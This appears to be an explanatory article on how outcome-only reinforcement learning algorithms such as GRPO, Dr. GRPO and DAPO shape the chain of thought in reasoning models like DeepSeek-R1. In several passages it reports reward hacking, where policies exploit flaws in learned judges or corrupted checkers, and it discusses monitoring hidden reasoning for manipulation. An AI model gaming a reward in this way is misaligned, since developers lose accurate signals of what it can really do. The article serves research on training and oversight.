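# How reinforcement learning for a score changes the reasoning that language models write

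## Language models, written reasoning and training by reward

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. OpenAI, DeepSeek and other developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and an update makes the text of the successful attempts more likely. The program usually checks only the answer, but training also changes the working, which is called the chain of thought (CoT). The CoT tends to grow longer, the model develops habits such as going back over earlier steps, and the text sometimes becomes harder to read. Developers and safety researchers read the CoT to find out what a model is doing, so it matters to them how the reward changes it.

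### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text: a common word, part of a rarer one, a few digits, a punctuation mark. For any sequence of tokens the model computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. To produce text, a computer draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. A setting known as the sampling temperature controls how often the draw lands on something other than the likeliest token. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on everything before it:

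$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that training sets.

Training starts with predicting the next token across a very large body of text. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), gives the objective as the average log-probability that the model assigns to each actual next token. Every token has equal weight, whether it comes from a careful proof or a careless forum post. The result is a base model, which continues text well but has no particular tendency to do what a user asks. Given an exam question, it may continue with an answer or with more exam questions.

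Supervised fine-tuning usually follows, with the same objective but different data. Developers collect prompts with good responses, and training raises the probability of those responses. If the responses contain worked solutions, the model learns to write worked solutions in the same style.

### Why writing out steps helps

A standard model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits what it can compute between the end of a question and the first token of an answer. Writing out intermediate steps lets it do more computation before it answers. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use the example of a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the prompt contained a sample question with only its answer. When the sample also included working, the model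 wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and then that 3 + 6 = 9. Once the 3 is in the text, it is part of the input to every later prediction, so only one easy addition remains. The text stores intermediate results, and the model can write more of it for a harder problem.

Wei and colleagues define a chain of thought as a series of intermediate steps in natural language that lead to the final output. The final output is what the model produces after those steps, such as an answer, a piece of code or an action.

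Wei and colleagues tested three other ways the extra text might help, using two large Google models and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. To test whether more tokens help simply by allowing more computation, they had the models replace the working with a row of dots as long as the equation would have been. Accuracy stayed about where it was without any working. To test whether the working only helps the models recall relevant knowledge, they moved it to after the answer, and again gained almost nothing. Writing only an equation, with no words, did not help much on GSM8K either, though it did on problems of one or two steps. So both the content of the steps and their position before the answer mattered. The test with dots is a little weaker than it looks, since nobody had trained these models to make use of dots.

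Only models with roughly 100 billion parameters (weights) benefited. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than with no chain. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains in which one large model had reached the right answer, and found that 48 were sound and two had reached it by coincidence. So for a model that had only seen a few examples in its prompt, a right answer was fair evidence of sound reasoning.

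### Reward in place of examples

Supervised fine-tuning needs somebody to supply the text that the model should produce. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score what the model does produce. In the vocabulary of that field, the model is a policy: a probability distribution over responses, which training adjusts. A rollout is one complete response sampled during training, chain of thought and final output together. The reward $r(x, y)$ is a number that some procedure attaches to the rollout. *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026) gives the aim in its compact standard form, with $\mathcal{D}$ for the set of training problems:

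$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

In words: choose the weights so that responses sampled from the policy earn the highest average reward.

The average is taken over the policy's own samples, so developers do not need to write example solutions, but training can strengthen only what the policy already produces at least occasionally. If the policy never solves a problem, it has no successful attempt at that problem to learn from. The symbol $y$ covers the whole rollout, while $r$ typically depends on a few tokens at the end. The update rule, called the policy gradient, uses the single value of $r$ to change the probability of every token in the rollout.

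### Where the reward comes from

Developers use human preferences to train for qualities such as helpfulness or tone. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the policy trains against those predictions. RLHF normally includes a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy diverges from a reference version of the model. This keeps the policy from changing too much as training raises its score.

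In mathematics and programming, software can check a result directly by comparing a number with the known answer or running code against a set of tests. Training a model with rewards based on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Where such a check is available, Wang and colleagues regard it as a stronger signal than subjective judgment. The signal is also sparse, because a rollout of several thousand tokens may receive only a single reward of one or zero.

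A reward can also come from scores for each step of the reasoning. People mark steps as right or wrong, and a process reward model is trained on these labels to score the steps in new text. The labels take a lot of work because somebody has to follow the reasoning, but they allow a mistake to lower the score of the step where it occurs.

An output reward depends only on the final output, and a CoT reward depends on the chain of thought. A program or a learned model can compute either kind. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek used learned models for both. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its helpfulness score depended only on the final summary that a user would see, while its harmlessness score also depended on the reasoning.

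### From prompting to DeepSeek-R1, 2022 to 2025

Chain-of-thought prompting, which Wei and colleagues published in January 2022, did not change the model's weights. Two months later, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, trained a model on its own written reasoning. They showed the model a few worked examples and had it write reasoning and an answer for every question in a dataset. They kept the attempts with correct answers, fine-tuned the original model on those, and used the improved model to generate the next batch, repeating this until accuracy stopped rising. For questions the model got wrong, they added the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then trained on that reasoning with the hint removed, as if the model had reached the answer unaided.

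On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, a 6-billion-parameter model trained with this loop scored 72.5%, compared with 60.0% for the same model fine-tuned on answers without reasoning. Its score was about the same as that of a model thirty times larger. Zelikman and colleagues point out that the procedure approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of one for a correct answer and zero otherwise.

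Zelikman and colleagues did not check the model's written reasoning during training, but assumed that reasoning which led to a right answer was better than reasoning which did not. They found some support for this. On questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training, crowdworkers were 30% more likely to rank the later explanation higher. They also describe cases where the assumption fails. With five options to choose from, a guess is right a fifth of the time, whatever reasoning precedes it. Some explanations for correct answers merely asserted that the chosen option had the property in question. When they raised the sampling temperature to collect more correct answers, a larger share of those answers followed wrong reasoning. In arithmetic, the reasoning then gradually became meaningless, and the model stopped improving.

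Uesato, Kushman and colleagues had measured this gap by November 2022, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K in two ways. For process supervision, which gives feedback on the steps, they fine-tuned it on solutions that people had written. For outcome supervision, they used a loop like STaR's, which filtered the model's attempts by final answer. The final-answer error rates were similar, at 22.3% for process supervision and 23.5% for outcome supervision, although outcome supervision needed only a few tokens of human-supplied text per question rather than hundreds.

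The models' working differed more. Human annotators read solutions with a correct final answer and found at least one wrong step in 11.4% of those from the process-trained model and 19.8% of those from the outcome-trained model. These figures are rough, since they rest on 200 problems per model, and the 19.8% becomes 7.9% if both annotators must agree on a mistake and 31.7% if one is enough. One problem asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The outcome-trained model correctly computed 6 masks a day, but then stated that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by 2 to get the right answer, 12.

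When Uesato and colleagues began the outcome training from the model that had already learned from human solutions, the rate of flawed working went from 11.4% to 12.1%, a change within the noise. The starting point seems to have mattered at least as much as the reward. They also trained a reward model to predict only whether the final answer would be right, and found that its judgments agreed with human labels of the individual steps more often (85%) than with the labels it had trained on (77%). They guess that recognising a bad step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

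In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) made the case for step scores with a much larger study. OpenAI, where they worked, paid for about 800,000 labels on single steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a harder set of competition problems. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on final answers, and used each to pick the best of many candidate solutions. The model trained on step labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of a held-out set of problems, clearly more than the model trained on final answers. On recent school and competition exams, the figures were 72.9% and 63.8% respectively. Lightman and colleagues attribute the advantage to credit assignment, the problem of working out which part of a long attempt caused it to fail. They argue that most attempts at hard problems contain an error somewhere, so labelling a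 whole attempt "wrong" gives little information. They attribute the near-tie in the earlier study to its smaller number of step labels.

However, their experiment only compared judges. They did not train the model that wrote the solutions against either judge, so they did not test their suggestion that step scores would make its reasoning easier to follow. According to *VeriGate* (2026), which summarizes later work, step scores do help with credit assignment, but the judge is itself a learned model with flaws, and a policy in training can find text that exploits them. This is a case of reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the intended task.

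Reasoning models became famous through systems trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post in which OpenAI announced its model o1 on 12 September, described an algorithm that teaches a model to "hone its chain of thought". Accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent on each problem. On the 2024 papers of AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, against 12% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model. The post did not explain how OpenAI computed the reward. According to the post, users would see only a summary of the reasoning, partly for commercial reasons and partly because OpenAI hoped to monitor the hidden text for signs of manipulation. OpenAI held that this monitoring would work only if nobody trained the text to comply with policies or please users.

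In November 2024, *Tulu 3*, an openly published recipe for further training a base model, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR). RLVR makes a small change to the older method, RLHF: it keeps the objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function. Others had already done this for mathematics alone, and *Tulu 3* extended it to instructions where a program can check whether the model followed them.

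DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, with a detailed account of its training. It trained one version, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first training it on human solutions. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct and whether the reasoning was placed between two tags, but not on the content of the reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the developers left the reasoning unconstrained because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. They also avoided learned judges for reasoning tasks because they had seen models exploit such judges during training.

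A reward that scores only the answer can still affect the steps before it. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains models to judge whether a given solution is correct, gives two conditions under which the writing must contain information about the steps: the validity of the steps determines the outcome, and the model cannot predict the outcome without writing. These conditions leave the text's language, length and style open, and a sentence about two days in a day can survive training as long as the final answer is 12.

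## How a reward for the final answer changes the text before it

The policy gradient changes the probability of every token in a rollout, including the reasoning, which no program checked. Its derivation shows why, and which features of the reasoning a reward for the final answer can control.

### The policy gradient

For one question $x$, the average reward is the reward of each possible response times its probability, summed over all responses:

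$$J(\theta) = \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

Training needs the gradient of $J$, the direction in which to change the weights so that $J$ rises fastest. The reward of a given response is a fixed number, so only the probabilities depend on the weights, and the gradient is $\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. No computer can go through every possible response. However, the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, which turns the sum into an average over responses that the model itself samples. The logarithm of a response's probability is in turn a sum over its tokens. Together these two steps give the policy gradient:

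$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right]$$

Each term in the sum is the change to the weights that would make one token more probable in its context. The multiplier $r(x,y)$ is the same in every term, so each of a thousand tokens of working has the same multiplier as the "12" at the end. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general derivation, in which each token's multiplier is the sum of the rewards that arrive after it. When the only reward comes at the end, every token's multiplier is that whole reward.

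Tokens with the same multiplier can change by different amounts. A model turns raw scores, one per vocabulary entry, into probabilities, and the gradient of the chosen token's log-probability with respect to its own score is $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. An update therefore barely changes a token at 99.9% but changes one at 30% considerably.

With rewards of one and zero, this formula only ever pushes text up. In practice, training subtracts a baseline $b$ from the reward, and the difference $r - b$ is the advantage. Responses that did better than the baseline have a positive advantage, and the update raises the probability of their tokens. Responses that did worse have a negative one, and the update lowers all their tokens, including any sound steps before the mistake. The subtraction leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible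 next tokens $v$ always sum to one:

$$\sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v) = \nabla_\theta \sum_v \pi_\theta(v) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Its use is to reduce the noise that comes from estimating an average with a limited number of samples.

### Group Relative Policy Optimization

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm widely used for RLHF, gets its baseline from a second network, the value model, which predicts the eventual reward from the text so far. *DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons for avoiding the value model. It is usually about as large as the policy, so it requires additional memory and computation. The reward is also hard to predict from partial text, because a model that revises its working may later contradict what it wrote earlier in the response.

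Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without the value model. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts $y_1, \dots, y_G$ for the same question and compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

The group's mean reward is $\bar{r}$, and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of its rewards.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that developers often sample many more responses per question than with PPO, since a rollout's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other responses. The group mean includes the rollout's own reward, which a strict baseline should exclude. Liu and colleagues show that this is harmless because, apart from the division by the standard deviation, it only multiplies the rollout's advantage over the average of the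 others by a constant (15/16 for a group of 16).

The full objective from *DeepSeekMath* is:

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \Big\{ \min\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \Big\}\right]$$

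Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in rollout $i$. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the current policy's probability for token $t$, divided by that token's probability when the model sampled the rollout. The number $\varepsilon$ limits how far that ratio can usefully move, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty.

Training usually makes several small updates on each batch of rollouts, so the policy drifts away from the version that generated them. At the first update every ratio is 1, and the gradient is the policy gradient with $A_i/|y_i|$ as the multiplier. Clipping limits the drift in later updates. With the common setting $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token stops contributing to the gradient once it has become 20% more probable than at sampling time if its advantage is positive, or 20% less probable if its advantage is negative. Taking the minimum of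 the clipped and unclipped expressions preserves the gradient when a token's probability has moved the wrong way, so training can still correct it.

DeepSeek estimates the KL term as $u - \log u - 1$, where $u$ is the reference model's probability divided by the current model's. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token, and *DeepSeek-R1* argues that this can keep responses short, because the total penalty grows with every token. GRPO instead includes the penalty directly in the objective.

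In DeepSeek's comparison on MATH problems, PPO with its usual settings did considerably worse than GRPO. PPO came close to GRPO after DeepSeek changed a parameter so that each token's advantage used the actual final reward instead of relying partly on the value model's later predictions of that reward.

*DeepSeek-R1* prints the objective in a slightly different form from *DeepSeekMath*, with one ratio for the whole response and no division by length.

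### Sixteen attempts at one question

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a question. Four are correct and earn a reward of 1, and twelve are wrong and earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each correct attempt has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = +1.73$, and each wrong one has $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$.

If the phrase "let me try small numbers" occurs in three of the correct rollouts and three of the wrong ones, the pushes on it add up to $3 \times 1.73 - 3 \times 0.58 \approx +3.46$, ignoring the division by length. The update makes the phrase more probable, whether or not trying small numbers helped to find the answer. The pushes cancel for a phrase that occurs in one correct and three wrong rollouts ($1.73 - 3 \times 0.58 \approx 0$), and for a phrase that occurs in all sixteen.

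The general rule is short. If a phrase occurs in $n$ rollouts, a share $s$ of which are correct, while a share $p$ of the whole group is correct, then

$$\text{net push} = \frac{n\,(s - p)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

The push depends on how common the phrase is and on how much better than average the rollouts containing it did. Nothing in it measures whether the phrase contributed to the result. (This is a simplification, since the same words in different contexts have different gradients, but they share weights and so tend to move together.)

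Some of these pushes happen by chance. If a phrase unrelated to success appears in six of the sixteen rollouts, it will appear in at least three of the four correct ones about 12% of the time. Over many groups these accidents cancel out, because rollouts with the phrase are as likely to succeed as rollouts without it. But a phrase that consistently accompanies a successful approach will become more common, even if the words themselves do nothing. For example, if the model tends to write "by symmetry" when it has chosen a geometric route that usually works, training will make the phrase more common along with the route.

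When all 16 rollouts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward. This happens often. At a success rate of 1%, all 16 answers are wrong in 85% of groups, and at 99%, all 16 are correct in 85% of groups.

### What else decides the content of the reasoning

Training on the final answer also reinforces the reasoning that helps produce it, even though nobody grades that reasoning. If writing 23 − 20 = 3 makes a correct total more likely, that line will appear more often in correct rollouts than in incorrect ones, so training will make the model more likely to write it.

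Training also reinforces text that merely accompanies a reward, and experimental evidence suggests that such text spreads as the formula predicts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors made by automatic checkers, describes an experiment on arithmetic tasks in which Egashira and colleagues altered the checker to also accept wrong responses with a particular feature. The damage to accuracy tracked the advantage of responses with that feature multiplied by how often the model produced it at the start. When the feature was the word "python", the trained model's accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. With a rule that worked only half the time, the advantage was too small for the model to pick up the habit.

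Training can amplify a habit of the base model over an equally successful alternative, because the phrasing that starts out more common gains more. If rollouts with either phrasing succeed half the time, a phrasing that occurs in six of the sixteen rollouts gets +3.46, and one that occurs in two gets +1.15. A phrase that the model never writes has $n = 0$ and gets no push.

The KL penalty works against all such movement, whatever its cause. For an objective consisting of the average reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from a fixed reference, the best possible policy has a known form:

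$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The penalty for moving away from the reference model leaves the relative odds of two responses with the same reward exactly as they were in that model. In principle, then, it would preserve the base model's style wherever the reward doesn't depend on style. In practice, it constrains the policy less. DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every few hundred steps, and many recipes leave the penalty out. Liu and colleagues argue that the penalty's purpose in RLHF was to keep the policy near text on which the learned reward model is accurate, and that a rule-based checker doesn't have this limitation. Their argument concerns accuracy, and the penalty may still have helped keep the text readable.

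### Two models with equal accuracy

Two models could each answer every question correctly in 60% of attempts, even if one writes clear proofs and the other writes only filler before its answer, such as repeated remarks about how interesting the problem is. Both would earn the same average reward on every question, so a developer could not tell them apart from the rewards alone. A reward for the final answer also does not push either model toward the other's way of writing.

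The same holds within a single model that sometimes writes proofs and sometimes filler. If both styles succeed equally often, then $s = p$ for each and the average push on each is zero. The balance between them then depends on what the base model wrote, any KL penalty, chance, and details of the algorithm unrelated to quality. If proofs succeed even slightly more often, the push favours proofs, and over enough steps it can outweigh these other factors.

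Such a tie can arise only on questions that the model can answer without any working. On harder ones, filler would cost it accuracy.

### Why wrong answers grow longer

The factor $1/|y_i|$ in GRPO, which averages over the tokens of each response, is the clearest example of an algorithmic detail that visibly affects reasoning. Liu and colleagues pointed out in March 2025 that it pushes the model toward longer responses when its answer is wrong.

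In the group of sixteen, each wrong rollout has an advantage of −0.58. Dividing by length gives each token −0.00058 if the rollout is 1,000 tokens long and −0.000058 if it is 10,000 tokens long. A rollout may already be certain to end in a wrong answer when the model chooses between finishing and starting over with "wait", which makes the response ten times as long. The division by length then pushes down the token that leads to the short response ten times as hard as it pushes down "wait". Because the probabilities of the possible next tokens must sum to one, some probability moves to "wait". Without the division, both options would get −0.58, and on average the probabilities would not shift.

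For correct answers the effect is reversed. Once the model has the right result, training raises the probability of a token that leads to ending soon more than that of a token that leads to more checking. The original GRPO therefore favours short correct responses and long incorrect ones.

Liu and colleagues also object to dividing by the standard deviation. The standard deviation is 0.5 for a question with 8 correct answers out of 16 and 0.24 for a question with only one, so dividing by it gives the second question about twice the weight of the first. As an unintended result, very hard and very easy questions count for more in training than those in between.

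Their correction, which they call Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), removes both divisions:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \min\big(\rho_{i,t}\tilde{A}_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\tilde{A}_i\big), \qquad \tilde{A}_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

The code replaces the length of each response with a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens the model may generate. It also has no KL term, because $\beta = 0$ by assumption.

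To test the correction, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model from Alibaba, on MATH questions with the original GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Under both, responses grew longer as the reward rose. Under the original GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off, but under Dr. GRPO this further growth largely stopped. On five test sets, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave substantially shorter wrong answers, with no loss of accuracy. A comparison on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, after extra training on mathematical text, gave similar results. Because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, the experiments do not isolate the effect of either, although one would expect removing the division by response length to shorten wrong answers.

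Liu and colleagues examined five open-source implementations of PPO and found the same mistake as in GRPO in all of them, although PPO's published formula doesn't divide by response length. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it does no harm because every sequence has the same length.

It is less clear how much this contributed to DeepSeek's own results. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* has no such division, though the code may have differed from the formula. The bias also could not explain all of the growth in length. Liu and colleagues found that R1-Zero's correct and wrong answers were both about eight times as long as the base model's, whereas the bias alone would have made correct answers shorter.

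### The changes in DAPO

In the same month, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, reported that they could not reproduce DeepSeek's results with plain GRPO. DeepSeek had trained Qwen2.5-32B, another Alibaba base model, to a score of 47 on the 2024 AIME. Yu and colleagues, who worked at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reached only 30 with the same model. They then published a modified algorithm, which reached 50 in half as many training steps. They left out the KL penalty, on the grounds that a model learning to write long reasoning has to move far from where it started, and added the other changes one by one:

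| Training method (each row adds to the one above) | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore responses cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 |
| Add a gradual penalty near the length limit | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight | 42 |
| Discard groups in which all responses score alike | 50 |

The size of each step depends on the order, so the table is only a rough guide to what each change is worth.

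Cut-off responses added noise to training because, by default, a response that ran into the length limit was scored as wrong, even if its reasoning was sound but unfinished. Leaving those responses out of the update made training much steadier. Gupta and Joshi cite later evidence that this helps when the limit is short but not when it is long. Yu and colleagues then added a penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to −1 at 20,480, so a response of 18,432 tokens loses half a point. With this penalty, the reward also depends on how long the reasoning is.

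Yu and colleagues changed the clipping because of what they call entropy collapse. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and under GRPO it fell quickly, until the rollouts in some groups were almost identical. They traced this partly to the upper clipping limit. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a probability of 0.9 can rise to certainty without reaching the limit, whereas a token at 0.01 reaches it at 0.012. They raised the upper limit to 0.28 and left the lower one at 0.2, since loosening the lower one would have let training push rare tokens to zero. The limit applies afresh to each new batch of rollouts, so the difference compounds. If a token rose exactly to the limit every time, it would take 22 batches to get from 1% to 50% under the old setting and 16 under the new one. A rare phrase that leads to correct answers therefore has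 a better chance of becoming common before training concentrates the probability on other phrases.

For the weighting of tokens, Yu and colleagues replaced the separate average over each response with one over all the tokens in the group:

$$\frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{G}|y_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\, 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_i\big)$$

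Yu and colleagues, unlike Liu and colleagues, started by noticing that very long responses often contained gibberish and repetition, which the original averaging barely penalised, and that the model learned too little from good long responses. Their change added only one point of accuracy but made length grow more steadily, which fits with Liu and colleagues' finding that their own correction affected length much more than accuracy. But Yu and colleagues kept the division by the standard deviation, unlike Liu and colleagues, and in their formula the tokens of a question with long responses still count for less than those of a question with short ones.

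The last change, called dynamic sampling, deals with uniform groups. As the model improves, it answers more questions correctly on every attempt, and those questions stop contributing to the update. Yu and colleagues kept sampling until they could fill each batch with questions that had at least one correct and one wrong response. Each step required more sampling, but training took fewer steps, and the overall training time hardly changed.

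### Which tokens carry the learning

The policy gradient gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, but only some of those tokens represent a real choice. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured this with the entropy at each position:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, write more than a million tokens on AIME problems. At about half the positions the entropy was below 0.01, so the next token was practically certain. Only a fifth of positions had an entropy above 0.672, roughly that of a coin toss between two tokens. The words with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose", which open a new step or change direction. Entropy was lowest at the ends of words and in pieces of code or formulas. The researchers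 call the uncertain positions forks. When they made the model's choices more random only at the forks, it did much better than when they did so only at the other positions, where extra randomness could turn the output into nonsense.

They then trained three Qwen3 base models with DAPO, once using the gradient from all tokens and once using only the gradient from the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. With the restricted gradient, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 63.5 on the 2024 AIME and 56.7 on the 2025 one, compared with 55.8 and 45.6 with the full gradient. The 14-billion model gained about 5 points on each, and the 8-billion model about 1. AIME has 30 problems a year, so a gain of 8 points corresponds to two or three problems. Training on only the other 80% of tokens did clearly worse than training on all of them.

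The $1-p$ factor in the gradient partly explains this. The gradient is small for tokens that are already almost certain, so leaving them out should do little harm. That does not explain why leaving them out helped the larger models. Wang and colleagues suggest that it preserves exploration, because the models' overall entropy stayed higher when they were trained only on the forks. Those models also wrote longer responses, by about 1,400 tokens on average for the largest one. There is little evidence from outside the Qwen family. A Llama model could solve only about 1% of the training questions until Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on Qwen's solutions, and they describe that comparison as less convincing.

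Training also left most forks in place. After 1,360 steps of ordinary DAPO on the 14-billion-parameter model, 87% of the highest-entropy positions were the same as in the base model. In this model, at least, the reward mostly changed the model's uncertainty at points where the base model was already unsure how to continue, and had much less effect on how it completed a word or an equation. Wang and colleagues attribute the stability of the other positions to pretraining and the need for fluent language.

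### What later work has kept

Developers have adopted these changes unevenly. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) starts from DAPO, including all four of its main changes, and builds on dynamic sampling. *AgentMath* (2025) drops the KL penalty and raises the upper clipping limit, but still divides by response length. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also drops the KL penalty, but keeps both divisions that Liu and colleagues objected to. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026), which trains a model to play Go, uses the 2024 formula unchanged. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) also states the formula with the division by length and the KL penalty.

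Four of the five papers state an objective that penalises each token of a wrong answer less the longer the answer is. These four appeared between nine and fourteen months after Liu and colleagues described the problem. Five papers are a small sample, and code can differ from the printed formula, as it did in the PPO libraries. When a model trained with such an objective writes at length before a wrong answer, the length may come partly from the averaging rather than from effort on a hard question.

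## How DeepSeek-R1 was trained on mathematics

DeepSeek trained two models from the same base. R1-Zero learned only from rewards for correct answers in the required layout. R1, the version meant for users, also learned from examples, many of which DeepSeek had filtered or rewritten to read well. As a result, much of the wording in R1's chains of thought comes from text that DeepSeek chose, while R1-Zero's wording comes from the base model and the reward.

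### The base model

DeepSeek-V3-Base has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly Chinese and English, from web pages and e-books. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the results of reinforcement learning partly to this text, which contained a great deal of mathematics, code and worked reasoning. The base model could therefore already write plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could select among them.

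At the start of training, the model got 15.6% of its answers right on the 2024 AIME. At that rate, if every problem were equally hard, all 16 attempts in a group would fail only about 7% of the time. Real problems vary in difficulty, and some groups on hard ones would have failed entirely, but there were many correct answers to reward from the first step.

DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning for R1-Zero because it suspected that human solutions leave out the reflection and checking that a model could learn from. The model could still have seen a chatbot's reasoning, because some of the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not add such text on purpose.

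In one experiment, DeepSeek applied its reinforcement learning method to Qwen2-Math-7B. Alibaba released that model in August 2024, a month before OpenAI announced o1, so its training data could not have included reasoning copied from o1. After about 10,000 updates, the model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME and 18.1% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. So the method can work without traces from an earlier reasoning model, although the training data presumably included ordinary worked solutions.

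### Questions, template and reward

DeepSeek-R1 was trained on about 26,000 mathematics questions, from regional contests to international olympiads. Each answer was a number, an expression or an equation. DeepSeek left out proofs because it is hard to check whether a proof is correct. As a result, the mathematical training included no questions in which the working itself was to be judged.

DeepSeek's other reasoning data consisted of programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. The science questions had four to eight options, so a blind guess would earn the reward between an eighth and a quarter of the time. Zelikman and colleagues had found the same weakness with five options.

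DeepSeek put every question into a fixed template describing a conversation in which an assistant first thinks about the problem and then answers, with the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another. The template does not tell the model to check its work or try a second method, because DeepSeek wanted to see what training would produce without such instructions.

DeepSeek then computed the reward using two rules, one for accuracy and one for format. The accuracy reward was 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 otherwise. For mathematics, the model had to put its answer in a box, using a standard typesetting command, so that a program could find it and compare it with the reference answer. For code, the program ran a set of tests. The format reward depended on whether the model put its reasoning between the designated tags. DeepSeek added the two rewards with equal weight.

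Learned reward models would have allowed a wider range of questions, including proofs. DeepSeek objected that the policy might exploit them, and that retraining them to keep up with the policy would take more computation and complicate the process. It had also tried process reward models, which score each step of a solution. These were useful for ranking finished solutions, but it was hard to define a step in general reasoning or to tell whether a given step was right. Labels from models were unreliable, and labels from people were too slow to collect at this scale.

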